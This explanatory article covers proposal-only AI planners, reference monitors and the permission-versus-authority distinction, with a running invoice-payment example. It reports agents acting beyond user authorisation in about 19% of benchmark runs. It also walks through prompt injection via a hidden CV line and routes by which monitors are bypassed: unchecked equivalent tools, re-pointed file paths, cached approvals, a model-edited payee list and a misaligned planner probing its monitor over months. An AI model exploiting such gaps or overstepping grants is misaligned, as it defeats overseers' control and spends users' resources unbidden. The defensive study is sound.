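# Proposal-only AI planners and the capabilities their overseers grant

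## A planner that may only propose

A proposal-only planner is an AI system that works out what to do but cannot do it itself. It describes an action, such as a payment or an email, and passes the description to other software. A monitor checks the description against rules set by an overseer, the person or organisation in charge. An executor, which holds the passwords and keys, then carries out whatever the monitor allows. Several research groups published such designs in 2026, when firms were giving large language models (LLMs, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) access to files, payment services and cloud servers.

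The idea is older than computing. Accountants call it separation of duties, meaning that whoever prepares a sensitive transaction does not also approve it. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) names an AI version after the Three Departments of imperial China, where one department drafted orders, another reviewed them and a third carried them out. Three ideas from computer security help measure what such a separation achieves. A reference monitor is a check that every request must pass. An object capability is a reference that both names a thing and gives the right to use it. A confused deputy is a privileged program tricked into using its powers for someone who lacks them.

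### From proposal to action

An LLM only produces text. To let one act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name and a format for its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the loop that follows. The model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments. The developer's program runs the operation, because the model "never runs anything on its own," and sends back the output. The model reads the output and either makes another tool call or stops.

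Every tool-using model already only proposes actions, in the limited sense that a separate program carries them out. But in the basic loop, that program runs every action the model proposes, so the separation has no practical effect. A proposal-only design adds a decision about whether to run each proposed action and gives the model no other way to act.

For example, a firm might use a planner to handle supplier invoices. The overseer has granted three powers: to read the invoice folder, to pay a supplier on a verified list up to €500 per payment, and to email the firm's auditor. A stationery supplier on the list sends a bill for €340.

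1. The planner proposes to read the new file. The monitor confirms that the file is in the invoice folder, and the executor returns its text.
2. The planner proposes a payment, giving the supplier, the amount and a reference.
3. The monitor looks for the supplier on the list, compares €340 with the limit and allows the payment.
4. The executor, which alone holds the bank credentials, sends the money.
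5. The bank's confirmation goes back to the planner, which may then propose an email to the auditor.

If the planner had proposed paying €5,000, or paying a supplier missing from the list, the monitor would have blocked the payment. Published systems use similar grants. In *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), a monitor allows payments only to the user's known billers. The monitor in *ToolFence* (2026) checks the tool, the sensitive arguments and the number of uses left, and its worked example permits a single payment of $100 to one payee. The invoice grant does not restrict the number of payments, and its €500 limit applies to each one separately.

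### Why designers separate planning from acting

An easier alternative is to tell the model in its system prompt to get approval before any dangerous action. Jing tested this on three models from different families, each of which judged 150 cases five times. Together they let through 78.1% of the dangerous operations and 94.7% of the attempts to disguise a forbidden one. One model took the words "please execute this" as authorisation. Even with the randomness setting at zero, repeated runs of the same case all agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. Jing concludes that a prompt requests compliance but does not enforce it.

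Jing's own architecture puts the check in ordinary code. On a larger set of 313 cases, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 98.3% with direct execution to 7.7% in the deployed version. The last part of that drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, came from adding an operating-system sandbox rather than from the policy check. The deployed version also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks.

Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, build the separation into the way an agent runs. The LLM draws up a plan as a graph of tool calls, in which each call waits for the ones it depends on. A separate execution layer schedules the calls and runs them. Before each one, a gate written in compiled code tests three conditions:

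t ∈ S,  I(t, p) ≤ min(σ, c),  C(t, p, u) = allow

Here t is the tool, p its arguments and u the user. S is the list of tools in scope. I is the impact of the call, on a scale where reading scores 0, writing 1 and deleting 2. The ceiling σ, which Guerin and Guerin call intent, comes from whoever started the task, and c is an optional cap on the particular tool. C is the response from an outside service that records which resources this user may access. The model sets none of these values. If an operator working at level 1 asks to delete a temporary file, the gate stops the call at the second condition, regardless of the planner's reason.

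KAIJU also hides refusals by reporting a blocked call as a generic failure, so the model cannot learn the wording of a rule by testing it. It can still learn something about the rules, because the system asks a model to repair failed steps, and a model that sees every deletion fail can infer that deletions are blocked. The published tests measure speed and completion. On complex queries, the fastest mode took 9.5 seconds, compared with 28.9 for a conventional loop, and it finished all ten of the hardest computations, while the loop finished eight. No test attacked the gate, and Guerin and Guerin acknowledge that they have not formally verified its safety properties.

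He and Yu (2026) state the same idea in *Sovereign Agentic Loops* as the Decoupling Principle, which holds that a reasoning model should produce "verifiable intent" and never hold "direct execution authority". In their cloud infrastructure setting, each proposal contains an action, a target, parameters and a justification, and it must pass two checks. One compares the action with the overseer's policy and the true state of the system. The other compares the justification with the facts, so a proposal to shut down a server for "high CPU utilization" fails if the server is running at 15% load.

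He and Yu put 2,500 unsafe proposals through the prototype, and it executed none of them. The policy check stopped 2,325. The remaining 175 satisfied the policy and failed only because their stated reasons contradicted the measurements. By the definition of the two checks, the prototype would have executed the same harmful actions if the planner had given true reasons for them.

The formal guarantee has the same limit. He and Yu prove "policy-bounded execution", meaning that every action the system carries out has a proposal that the checks approved. The proof assumes that every change to the system goes through the executor, which they arrange by keeping all credentials with write access on the executor's side. It also makes the strong assumption that the monitor has all the information needed to judge whether a proposal is safe. Even then, the theorem rules out only unapproved actions,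 and the policy may still approve things the overseer would hate. He and Yu's "execution authority" is closer to what security researchers call permission, the right to act on a thing directly. In security research, authority also includes what a party can cause through others, so a planner with no permissions can still have plenty of it.

Fokou (2026), in *Parallax*, makes the boldest claim for separating the planner from execution. Fokou assumes that an attacker fully controls the planner, and runs it in a process with no files, network or command line. Fokou states that such a planner cannot harm the host machine because it cannot execute anything. However, the executor has full access to the machine, so the host's safety also depends on the monitor that checks the planner's tool calls. Fokou tested this check by sending it 280 harmful calls directly, as an attacker-controlled planner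 would. The default configuration blocked 98.9% of them, letting about three through, and the strictest configuration blocked them all. Fokou's claim does not cover a planner that talks the user into doing the damage by hand, or a flood of individually legitimate actions that uses up resources.

### What the arrangement does well

The separation is still useful because it gives the overseer one place to check. KAIJU's gate treats a call the same way whether it came from the original plan or a later repair, and Jing's gate returns the same decision for the same action whichever model proposed it. An overseer can read and test a few hundred lines of policy code, which nobody can do with the inside of an LLM.

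Keeping credentials away from the model prevents an attacker who captures it from stealing them, but the captured model can still request anything the credentials allow. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an earlier layout in which code written by the model ran in the same container as the access tokens. An attacker who persuaded the model to read its own environment could use the tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions. The redesign keeps the tokens in a vault the model cannot reach. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, command-line tools now receive only a placeholder, and the real key is added to the request at the network boundary, only for approved domains. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) goes further and ties each approval to one action with an expiry date, so that a captured model "can propose an action, but cannot mint authority to execute it".

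Revocation also becomes easy. When an administrator changes a key in Anthropic's vault, running sessions use the new value on their next call. In He and Yu's design, temporary credentials expire once the action is complete. In the invoice case, the overseer can remove a supplier from the list, and the next proposal to pay that supplier fails without anyone retraining or persuading the planner, though this does not recover money already paid.

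There is also a log, which Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes as a record of every model call, tool call and result, from which an engineer can reconstruct a whole run. He and Yu replayed 7,500 harmless actions from their log, and every one matched. But logs need testing under load. Jing found that two programs writing at once silently lost 9.66% of the records, and eight lost 31.32%.

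### The steered planner and the misaligned planner

People who want this separation have two different worries, and the same monitor has to deal with both.

One is that a well-meaning planner reads something that steers it. The usual cause is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it should treat only as data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the system may do so. SQL injection, an older attack that smuggles commands into a database through a web form, can be prevented because a database can keep commands and data apart. An LLM has no such separation because it predicts the next piece of text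 from all the text so far, and David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem. He advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call. For the invoice planner, the hostile text could be a line in a supplier's PDF.

The other worry is that, even without an attacker, the planner may pursue a goal the overseer did not want. Suppose the firm rates its planner by how few invoices remain open at the end of the month, and the planner starts paying the doubtful ones, even though none of the documents it read were written to deceive it. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from NIST, the US standards agency, lists this risk separately from hostile data, and NIST's announcement describes it as models that may harm security "even in the absence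 of adversarial inputs".

A planner can also go wrong without an attacker if it starts from a false premise. Anthropic has described incidents in cybersecurity tests where Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A filter for hostile text is not built to catch a false premise that comes from the test itself.

A designer can keep untrusted text away from the planning model, as in the dual-LLM pattern, where a second model without tools reads that text instead. This helps when planted text would steer the planner, but not when the planner itself is misaligned. Someone who plants a line in an invoice usually has to guess what the monitor will allow, whereas a misaligned planner works under that monitor every day, so it can learn what the monitor allows and spread a scheme over months. A monitor that checks only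 the proposal cannot distinguish the two cases, because a €480 payment to a listed supplier looks the same whatever led the planner to propose it.

### What a sequence of proposals can bring about

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a precise test for the steered planner. It compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if the reference agent also has every leak it has. Suppose an assistant sends its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker gains nothing by injecting a demand for the calendar, because an ordinary meeting request would have produced it. If an injected demand makes the assistant send a password-reset code, that does count as a leak, because the plan never sends one.

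This test covers only part of the invoice case because it measures leaks. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* points out that an injected money transfer can pass, since it may reveal only what the attacker wrote. Dongol also leaves the planner's correctness out of scope. If the plan is misaligned, the reference agent follows the same plan, and the comparison shows no problem.

A standard that covers both worries has to start from the overseer. Under a fixed grant G and its accompanying policy, the planner may submit any sequence of proposals, choosing each one after seeing the results of those before. The monitor allows some, the executor carries them out, and the suppliers, the bank and the auditor respond. Let R(G) be the set of effects that at least one such sequence can bring about, and let A be the set of effects that the overseer authorised. The effects that matter are those in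 R(G) but outside A. Because R(G) covers every possible sequence, it is the same whether an outsider's text or the planner's own aim produced the proposals.

If the monitor and the executor work correctly, a single €5,000 transfer is outside R(G). A €480 payment to a listed supplier that delivered nothing is inside R(G), and whether it is also in A depends on what the overseer authorised by listing that supplier. Evaluating any grant therefore means asking which effects some sequence of proposals can bring about, and which of those effects the overseer never authorised.

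## Permission, authority and what counts as authorised

The set R(G) includes effects that a planner brings about through other parties, such as an executor that sends money or an auditor who acts on an email. These effects count towards the planner's authority, even though it has no permission to use the bank account or the mailbox. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), set out this distinction between permission and authority with two users, Alice and Bob, adapting earlier work by Bishop and Snyder.

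### Bob and the password file

Alice has permission to read /etc/passwd, a file that lists the accounts on a Unix computer. Bob does not, and the operating system stops him if he tries to open it. But Alice also has permission to send messages to Bob, and she sends him copies of its text. Bob therefore has authority to read the file, even though he lacks permission.

Bob's authority depends both on Alice's permission to read the file and write to him, and on her choice to pass the text on. If either changes, he loses that authority. Nobody has broken a rule, and a record of who opened the file would list only Alice.

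Alan Karp offers a more everyday case in the replies to Nicol's *Permity* (2026), a post on a capability-security mailing list. Only a website's administrator and its web server have permission to read the file that holds the home page, but every visitor sees the file's contents because the server reads it and sends them out. Someone who looks only at permissions might therefore wrongly decide that the file is a safe place for secrets. Karp adds that a party's authority can change while its permissions stay the same, because authority depends on the behaviour of whatever the party calls. If the invoice firm reprogrammed its executor to reorder the goods after each payment, the planner would gain authority to order goods, though nobody had changed the planner or its grant.

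Looking only at permissions has misled researchers too. Suppose Alice wants to lend Bob access to Carol and take it back later. She gives him access to a forwarding program that passes his messages to Carol until Alice switches it off. Redell described this pattern in 1974, but later authors still argued that capability systems could not revoke access. Miller and Shapiro trace the mistake to counting only permissions. Bob only ever had permission to use the forwarder, and he still has that permission after Alice switches the forwarder off. For the same reason, a security officer who asks for everyone with permission to access Carol will get a list that omits Bob, even while the forwarder is on. An investigator who asks the invoice firm's bank who can use the account will likewise find the executor but not the planner.

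### Two kinds of bound

An analyst usually cannot predict exactly what Bob will be able to do, because that depends on what everyone around him does. But Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to calculate a limit on what he can do.

An arrangement-only bound uses only the map of who has permission to act on what. If Alice can read a file and message Bob, the map contains a path from the file to Bob. The bound in effect treats every program on the map as hostile, so it includes Bob reading the file even if Alice would never send it. This method can reliably rule out an outcome when no path leads to it, but otherwise shows only that the outcome may be possible.

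A partially behavioural bound also uses what the analyst knows about how some parties behave. If Alice is a program that only gives Bob the number of lines in the file, Bob cannot get the text, and the analyst's answer to whether he can changes from "maybe" to "no". Miller and Shapiro recommend the arrangement-only method for possible adversaries and the behavioural method for parties whose conduct the analyst has good reason to trust.

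The two methods give different answers for the invoice planner. Suppose the firm's account holds €200,000 and the executor's credentials can pay anyone. The planner can send proposals to the monitor, the monitor can pass them to the executor, and the executor can move money. An analyst who considers only this arrangement would conclude that the planner might send all €200,000 to a stranger. If the analyst also considers the monitor's code, which checks the supplier list and the €500 limit, one proposal can move at most €500, and only to a listed supplier. That lower limit holds only if the monitor and the executor behave as their designers intended. If the firm instead gave the executor a separate account holding €5,000, the bound from the arrangement alone would fall to €5,000 and would hold even if the monitor failed.

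Analysts can ask a similar question about permission: could Bob ever gain permission to read the file, given the system's rules for changing permissions? Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in a 1976 paper that a designer can write rules for which this question is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can always answer it correctly. Miller and Shapiro call writing such rules "depressingly easy". Readers often take the paper to prove that the question is never decidable, a misreading that Miller and Shapiro correct in a footnote. The question is decidable under some other rules, and researchers had shown this for at least three protection systems. For the invoice planner the question is trivial, because no proposal can change the grant. It is harder to determine what the planner can cause without gaining any new permission.

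Later work made these ideas more exact. In *Patterns of Safe Collaboration*, Spiessens (2007) built a tool that automates the behavioural calculation. Given a description of the parties, it checks whether the limits on the trusted ones guarantee safety, and lists alternative restrictions on those parties that would guarantee it while still letting them do their jobs. In *Permission and Authority Revisited*, Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016) replaced the informal definitions of permission and authority with precise ones, using a small model of an object-oriented programming language. They distinguish current, eventual, behavioural and topological bounds, where "topological" refers to the shape of the permission map.

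Devriese (2016), in *Reasoning about Object Capabilities using Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity*, argued that a bound based on topology alone is "fundamentally insufficient" for reasoning about programs of this kind. For example, the €200,000 bound is correct, but it would be the same whether the monitor was careful or approved everything.

### Why "no permissions" can mislead

Whether a party has a permission depends on which layer of the system the analyst takes as setting the rules. Miller and Shapiro call this choice the frame of reference, and write, "Permission is relative to a frame of reference. Authority is invariant." In one of their examples, a small program acts as a one-way channel that lets one program, Q, write numbers and another, Bond, read them. If the analyst takes the underlying system as setting the rules, Q has permission to use the writing end of the channel,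 and has authority but not permission to send numbers to Bond. If the analyst counts the channel as part of the rules, Q has permission to send numbers to Bond. Q's authority is the same in both cases because it can cause the same things.

The bank permits the executor, but not the planner, to make payments. The firm's policy allows the planner to read invoices, pay listed suppliers and email the auditor. A software vendor who says that the model has no permissions is therefore right about the bank's permissions, but the planner can still spend the firm's money through the executor.

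### The authority of a planner that only proposes

The argument that a proposal-only planner has authority needs three premises.

1. A party's authority includes the effects it causes through others by interactions that the system allows.
2. The system allows the planner to submit proposals.
3. The executor carries out a proposal if the monitor allows it, and otherwise does nothing.

It follows that a planner with no permission over the account, the folder or the mailbox has authority over every effect of every proposal the monitor would allow. Premise 1 is Miller and Shapiro's definition. Premises 2 and 3 describe the design, and a designer cannot drop them because an executor that ignored proposals would be useless. Strictly, the planner has one permission, to send text to the monitor, and all its authority comes through that permission.

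The argument gives a formula for the effects available through a single proposal. Let P be the set of proposals the planner can write, and let M(p) be the monitor's decision on a proposal p under the grant G. Let E(p) be everything that follows if the executor carries out p, including how people and other systems respond. The bound is then the union of the effects of all the proposals that the monitor would allow:

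B(G) = ⋃ { E(p) : p ∈ P and M(p) = allow }

R(G) is at least as large as B(G), because a series of proposals can have effects that no single one has.

To work this out for the invoice planner, suppose the folder holds 200 files and the list has 40 suppliers.

- The planner can read any of the 200 files, and so learn what they contain.
- It can pay any of the 40 suppliers any amount from €0.01 to €500.00. That makes 40 × 50,000, or 2,000,000, combinations of supplier and amount, each with whatever reference text the bank accepts.
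- It can send any message that the mail system accepts to one address, the auditor's.

If 60 bills are due this month, the firm wants 60 of those 2,000,000 possible payments, or 0.003%. This ratio shows how much more the grant permits than the job requires, but it is a poor measure of danger, because nobody would have a reason to make most of the other payments.

The effects of the email power depend on the auditor, though it looks the most harmless of the three. If the auditor freezes payments to any supplier reported for fraud, the planner has authority to freeze payments to any supplier, even though the grant doesn't list that power. To find E(p) for an email, the overseer has to know how the recipient will react.

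The bound can also be too generous. As Miller and Shapiro point out, knowledge rather than permission limits access to data, so a planner cannot email the auditor a password it does not know and cannot guess. The bound can be too tight as well, because the formula leaves out the effects of refused proposals, which may fill a log or set off an alarm.

### Two objections

One objection is that if an overseer, such as a manager, reads a proposal and freely chooses to approve it, the payment seems to be the overseer's doing and not the planner's. This objection cannot apply to the invoice monitor, which is ordinary code, but it could apply to the larger payments that many firms send to a person for approval.

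Alice, however, also decides freely, and can stop sending copies at any time. Bob still has authority for as long as she sends them. Her freedom affects how much authority he has, and the manager's freedom affects the planner's authority in the same way. If the manager would refuse every payment above €5,000, those payments lie outside the planner's authority. If she approves anything with a plausible explanation, the planner's authority covers every payment it can plausibly explain.

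The objection is right about blame, since a person who approves a payment bears a responsibility that software cannot. But the law does not always accept approval as an excuse. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) sets out American law on people who act for others. Under section 8.06, a principal's consent excuses otherwise disloyal conduct only if the agent acted in good faith, dealt fairly and disclosed the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgement. A human clerk with a personal stake in a payment could not rely on approval he obtained without mentioning that the supplier had delivered nothing.

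A planner that only writes proposals can still have authority, because authority concerns what a party can cause, even when someone else performs the act. The visitor to Karp's website, for example, only asks for a page, and the server does all the reading. The other objection, that advising is not acting, is true but concerns only who performs the act. A consultant who recommends a merger has not merged anything, but may still have authority over the client's business. That authority ranges from none, if the client ignores every report, to a great deal, if the client signs whatever arrives. Within the limits of the grant, the invoice firm is like the client who signs everything, because nobody considers whether a €480 payment is a good idea before the money leaves.

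### Three meanings of "authorised"

In security, a party can have authority to do something that nobody wanted it to do. Matt Rice points out, in the discussion that Nicol started, that the word is confusing because "has authority" sounds like "is authorised". "Authorised" itself has at least three meanings. It can mean that the grant covers the call, that someone approved the call, or that the effect fits the purpose of the task. A call can be authorised in one sense but not another, even in ordinary cases such as the ones below, where a manager may approve payments above the planner's €500 limit.

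| Payment | Grant covers the call | A person approved it | Effect fits the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| €340 to a listed supplier for paper it delivered | Yes | No | Yes |
| €480 to a listed supplier that delivered nothing | Yes | No | No |
| €900 for a real repair, approved by the manager | No | Yes | Yes |
| €900 for an invented repair, approved by the manager | No | Yes | No |

The policy and the log are enough to fill in the two middle columns. The last column requires facts from outside the system, such as whether the paper arrived, and some idea of why the firm set up the task.

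The set A, the effects that the overseer authorised, is useful only if "authorised" is meant in the third sense. If A meant whatever the grant covers, every payment that a working monitor let through would count as authorised, and no overseer could discover that a grant was too wide.

In the same discussion, Rob Meijer illustrates the gap with a borrowed car. If he lends a friend his car so that the friend can drive his pregnant wife to the hospital, the friend can also drive it into a canal. Meijer did not intend that, but he has no way to lend a car that will only go to the hospital.

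*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who observed that people can use a delegated power for more purposes than they are permitted to. Kolt takes an example from a 2023 article by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform. The instruction doesn't specify which platform to use, what kinds of deals to make or which customers to target. A principal may leave such gaps deliberately, because the agent will be better placed to decide when the choices arise. A more detailed grant of authority would close some of the gaps but also remove some of the judgement that the principal wanted to delegate.

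### Actual and apparent authority in law

Agency law, the centuries-old law on people who act for others, uses "authority" differently from computer security. It recognises two main kinds of authority, and *Apparent Authority* (Open Casebook, 2024) explains that they differ in whose reasonable belief counts.

Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, an agent has actual authority when, at the time of acting, "the agent reasonably believes" that the principal wants the act done, judging by what the principal has said or done. Section 2.02 extends this authority to acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. In Open Casebook's example, a customer asks a mechanic to fix some brakes. The customer hardly needs to authorise turning a half-inch socket anticlockwise, but the request does not obviously cover opening a laboratory for new braking technology. Actual authority is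 close to the third meaning of "authorised", because it depends on what the principal wants. A human clerk who knew that a supplier had delivered nothing would have no actual authority to pay it €480, even if the payment system accepted the request.

Section 2.03 describes apparent authority as a power to affect the principal's legal relations when a third party reasonably believes the actor has authority and that belief is traceable to the principal. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a shop's chatbot that issued a discount code, although the business had never authorised it to offer discounts. A customer placed a large order with the code in the comments and paid a deposit. The business refunded the deposit and cancelled the order, so nobody had to settle whether the promise was binding. The legal question in such a case is what the business had led customers to believe the chatbot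 could do.

Apparent authority resembles authority in the security sense, because both are powers to cause effects that the principal may not want. It also weakens one advantage of proposal-only designs, that an overseer can withdraw a power at once. Under section 3.11 of the Restatement, ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts as long as third parties can reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. A firm can immediately stop its planner from sending orders and still face a dispute with a supplier who does not know that the planner's authority has ended.

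Agency law applies to AI systems only by analogy. Kleinberger's agency textbook (2011) states that a computer program cannot be an agent in law, and Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* (2020), finds that the Restatement treats programs as mere instruments of the people who use them. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) looks to agency law for help with liability when an AI agent exceeds its authority, but warns against treating the system as if it were human. Actual authority is especially hard to apply to AI systems because it depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and Kolt notes that what an AI agent "knows" is still an open scientific question.

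### How often AI agents exceed their instructions

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often AI agents go beyond what their users asked for. In the opening example, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes a list, but also archives several threads and deletes some promotional messages. The user loses nothing important, so the agent would pass a test that checked only for harm.

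Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark from 44 documented cases in which a real agent overstepped. They turned each case into a task that states the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and the actions that fall outside the instruction. In one task, the user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, but not post there. They then varied the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure to expand the 44 cases to 286 tasks in ten areas of life and work. The pressures include vague instructions, tempting shortcuts and, in some tasks, hostile text planted by an outsider.

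Every task ran in a simulated environment designed to leave the forbidden action possible, and the agent could ask a simulated user for guidance. Four models ran at two levels of reasoning effort in each of three harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs.

The agents acted outside their authorisation in 19.2% of the runs. The four models' average rates ranged from 15.4% to 23.7%. Among individual configurations, the lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3, both at high reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate also varied by harness, from 13.5% in OpenAI's to 18.9% in Anthropic's. Reasoning effort made almost no difference overall, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Of the completed runs, 19.1% included a forbidden action, so completing a task did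 not indicate that an agent had stayed within its authorisation.

In 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the type of pressure, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than under malicious instructions (17.6%). Agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others, but Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not prove that asking caused the difference.

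The study's design does not support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised. Every task is based on a known failure and includes a pressure meant to provoke one, so the rate in everyday work could be much lower. On the other hand, the benchmark counts only the forbidden actions listed for each task and misses any others. The runs were also limited to five minutes and 35 turns.

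The 19.2% shows that a planner may well propose things its user did not want, even when nobody is attacking it. It is not a failure rate for proposal-only designs, because there was no monitor between the agents and their tools. A monitor would stop some of the unwanted proposals, but only those the overseer had anticipated when writing the grant.

Scope was sometimes difficult to judge. For most actions, an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the record of the run and decided whether a listed action had occurred, with help from automatic checks on changed files. A human who labelled 100 runs without seeing the model's verdicts agreed with it on 97. In one task where they differed, a performer had asked the agent to send a booking agent the dates of past shows. The agent was forbidden to send the full export, which included unreleased recordings and guest lists. It sent the dates along with the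 venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. The human thought this went beyond the request, while the model accepted the extra details as context. A monitor that checked only the tool and the recipient would have allowed the full export as well as the dates and the extra details.

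## The reference monitor that checks each proposal

The €500 limit on the invoice planner's payments holds only if the monitor works as its designers intended. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) called such a component a reference monitor and set three requirements that are still the standard in computer security: nobody can tamper with the monitor, every request goes through it, and it is small enough to analyse.

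### The problem Anderson was solving

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson, writing for a panel of experts, was worried about the "malicious user", who has a legitimate account and writes programs to get at other people's data. Most computers of the time checked the memory references of users' programs but not those of the operating system, which needed access to everything. A user could bypass the checks by getting some part of the operating system to fetch data for him. Operating systems had more than 100,000 instructions, and a flaw in any of them could expose the whole machine, so nobody could show that such a system was secure.

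Anderson proposed putting the security decisions in one small part of the system. Drawing on work by Lampson and by Graham and Denning, he described a monitor that compares each reference a program makes with a record of what that program's user may access. It also checks the kind of access, since a user may be allowed to read a file but not to change it. The monitor had to check the operating system's own references too, and be small enough for engineers to test "exhaustively if necessary".

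*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states as a general principle, complete mediation, that every request must go through the monitor: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." It applies this principle to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. It also recommends refusing access unless a rule permits it, because a mistake in a rule that permits something usually blocks legitimate work and someone complains, while a mistake in a rule that forbids something usually lets an action through, and nobody may notice.

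In a proposal-only design, the planner corresponds to Anderson's malicious user and a proposal to a memory reference. Anderson's approach carries over well because it doesn't depend on why a program makes a request, so it applies to both the steered and the misaligned planner.

### Every route to an effect

Complete mediation is hard to achieve for a planner because most monitors check named tools, and the same effect is often available through several of them. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, define two actions a and a′ as equivalent when they have the same effects:

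a ≡ a′ if and only if Effects(a) = Effects(a′)

If the invoice planner also had a web browser and a command line, it could send the supplier list to an outsider by email, web request or shell command. A monitor that inspected only email recipients would miss the other two routes. Zheng and Yang conclude that mediation has to cover the whole class of equivalent effects. A single unchecked route voids the guarantee for that class. They advise designers to start from the effects they want to control and look for every way to cause them, including direct calls to software libraries, other agents, and procedures that run after a failure.

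Zheng and Yang tested this with 2,560 simulated attacks. A list of permitted tool names stopped none of them, and their full system stopped them all. When they left one alternative route unchecked, attacks succeeded in 24 of the 128 categories. They designed both the attacks and the defence, and no language model took part, so the results confirm that the code follows the design but are little help in estimating how often real attacks would succeed.

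An action can also change after the monitor has approved it. In one of Zheng and Yang's examples, a gateway approves a payment to "merchant 9", and a separate program then converts that name into a bank account number. If that program substitutes an attacker's account, the tool and the amount still match what the gateway approved. The monitor therefore has to check the account number the bank will receive, or verify the conversion.

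*Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem with timing. The tests covered agents built with LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw, which are software frameworks that connect models to tools. Each agent checked a file path while it led to a harmless report. The researchers then redirected the path to a private file, and all four agents read that file because nothing checked the path again when they opened it.

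Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism towards any design that saves time by remembering the result of a check. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a monitor that does this deliberately. When no preset rule covers a request, a language model decides, and the monitor reuses its answer for the rest of the run. The model can also widen a permission from one item to a location above it, for example from a file to everything in its folder. If a confidential file later appeared in that folder, the agent could open it without a new decision.

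Tools that run code create a larger gap, because a monitor may approve a call to run a script without knowing what the script will do. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, argue that a monitor at the level of tool calls can only assume complete mediation, because it checks only the actions that the agent declares. Their monitor sits outside a virtual machine that contains the whole agent. It checks every file or network operation that leaves the machine, whether a tool call or a script caused it. The check adds about two milliseconds per operation.

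This guarantee assumes that the virtual machine has no other exits. The monitor also has to interpret each operation, since a payment reaches it as a web request rather than as a supplier and an amount. The monitor has to sit lower in the system as the planner's tools become more general, but checking tool calls may be enough for the invoice planner, which has three narrow tools and cannot run code.

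### A policy the planner cannot influence

A tamperproof monitor needs both tamperproof code and a tamperproof policy. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, even if someone drafts the policy long before the task begins. Under this rule, hostile text in an invoice can change the account number in a proposal but not the list of verified accounts the monitor checks that number against. If a model could add to the list, the same text could change both.

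The invoice firm could easily break this rule by accident. Suppose a clerk saves time by letting the planner copy bank details from new invoices into the supplier list. If a fraudster sends an invoice with a false account number, the planner copies it to the list, and the monitor correctly finds it there. The planner now controls whom the firm may pay, even though nobody has changed the monitor's code.

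The monitor also depends on the facts it looks up. *Agenra* (2026) gives the example of a monitor that correctly follows its rule to look up an address but gets the wrong one from a compromised directory. The overseer therefore has to protect the directory as carefully as the monitor.

In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) let a language model write the policy for a monitor that checks coding agents. The monitor, also called Tether, runs each command in a throwaway copy of the system, observes the effects, and makes them permanent only if the policy allows them. The model drafted the policy, which has 24 rules, and revised it after trials on recorded agent runs. Sistla and colleagues then used Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, to confirm that the policy meets seven guarantees, including that data marked secret never leaves the local network.

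Mellafe Zuvic's rule would exclude this policy because a model wrote it. The proofs remove much of the danger, since a badly drafted rule cannot break any of the seven guarantees, but they do not protect against mistakes the guarantees do not cover. Letting a model draft the policy is therefore easier to defend when people write the guarantees and the drafting model is not the planner the policy will constrain.

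### Rules or a model as the judge

Many developers use a second language model as the monitor, which reads each proposal and decides whether the action is safe. Anderson's third requirement counts against this, because nobody can inspect a language model line by line or test it on every possible input. Saltzer and Schroeder explained that inspection matters because ordinary users rarely try to do what a protection mechanism should prevent, so normal use does not reveal its flaws.

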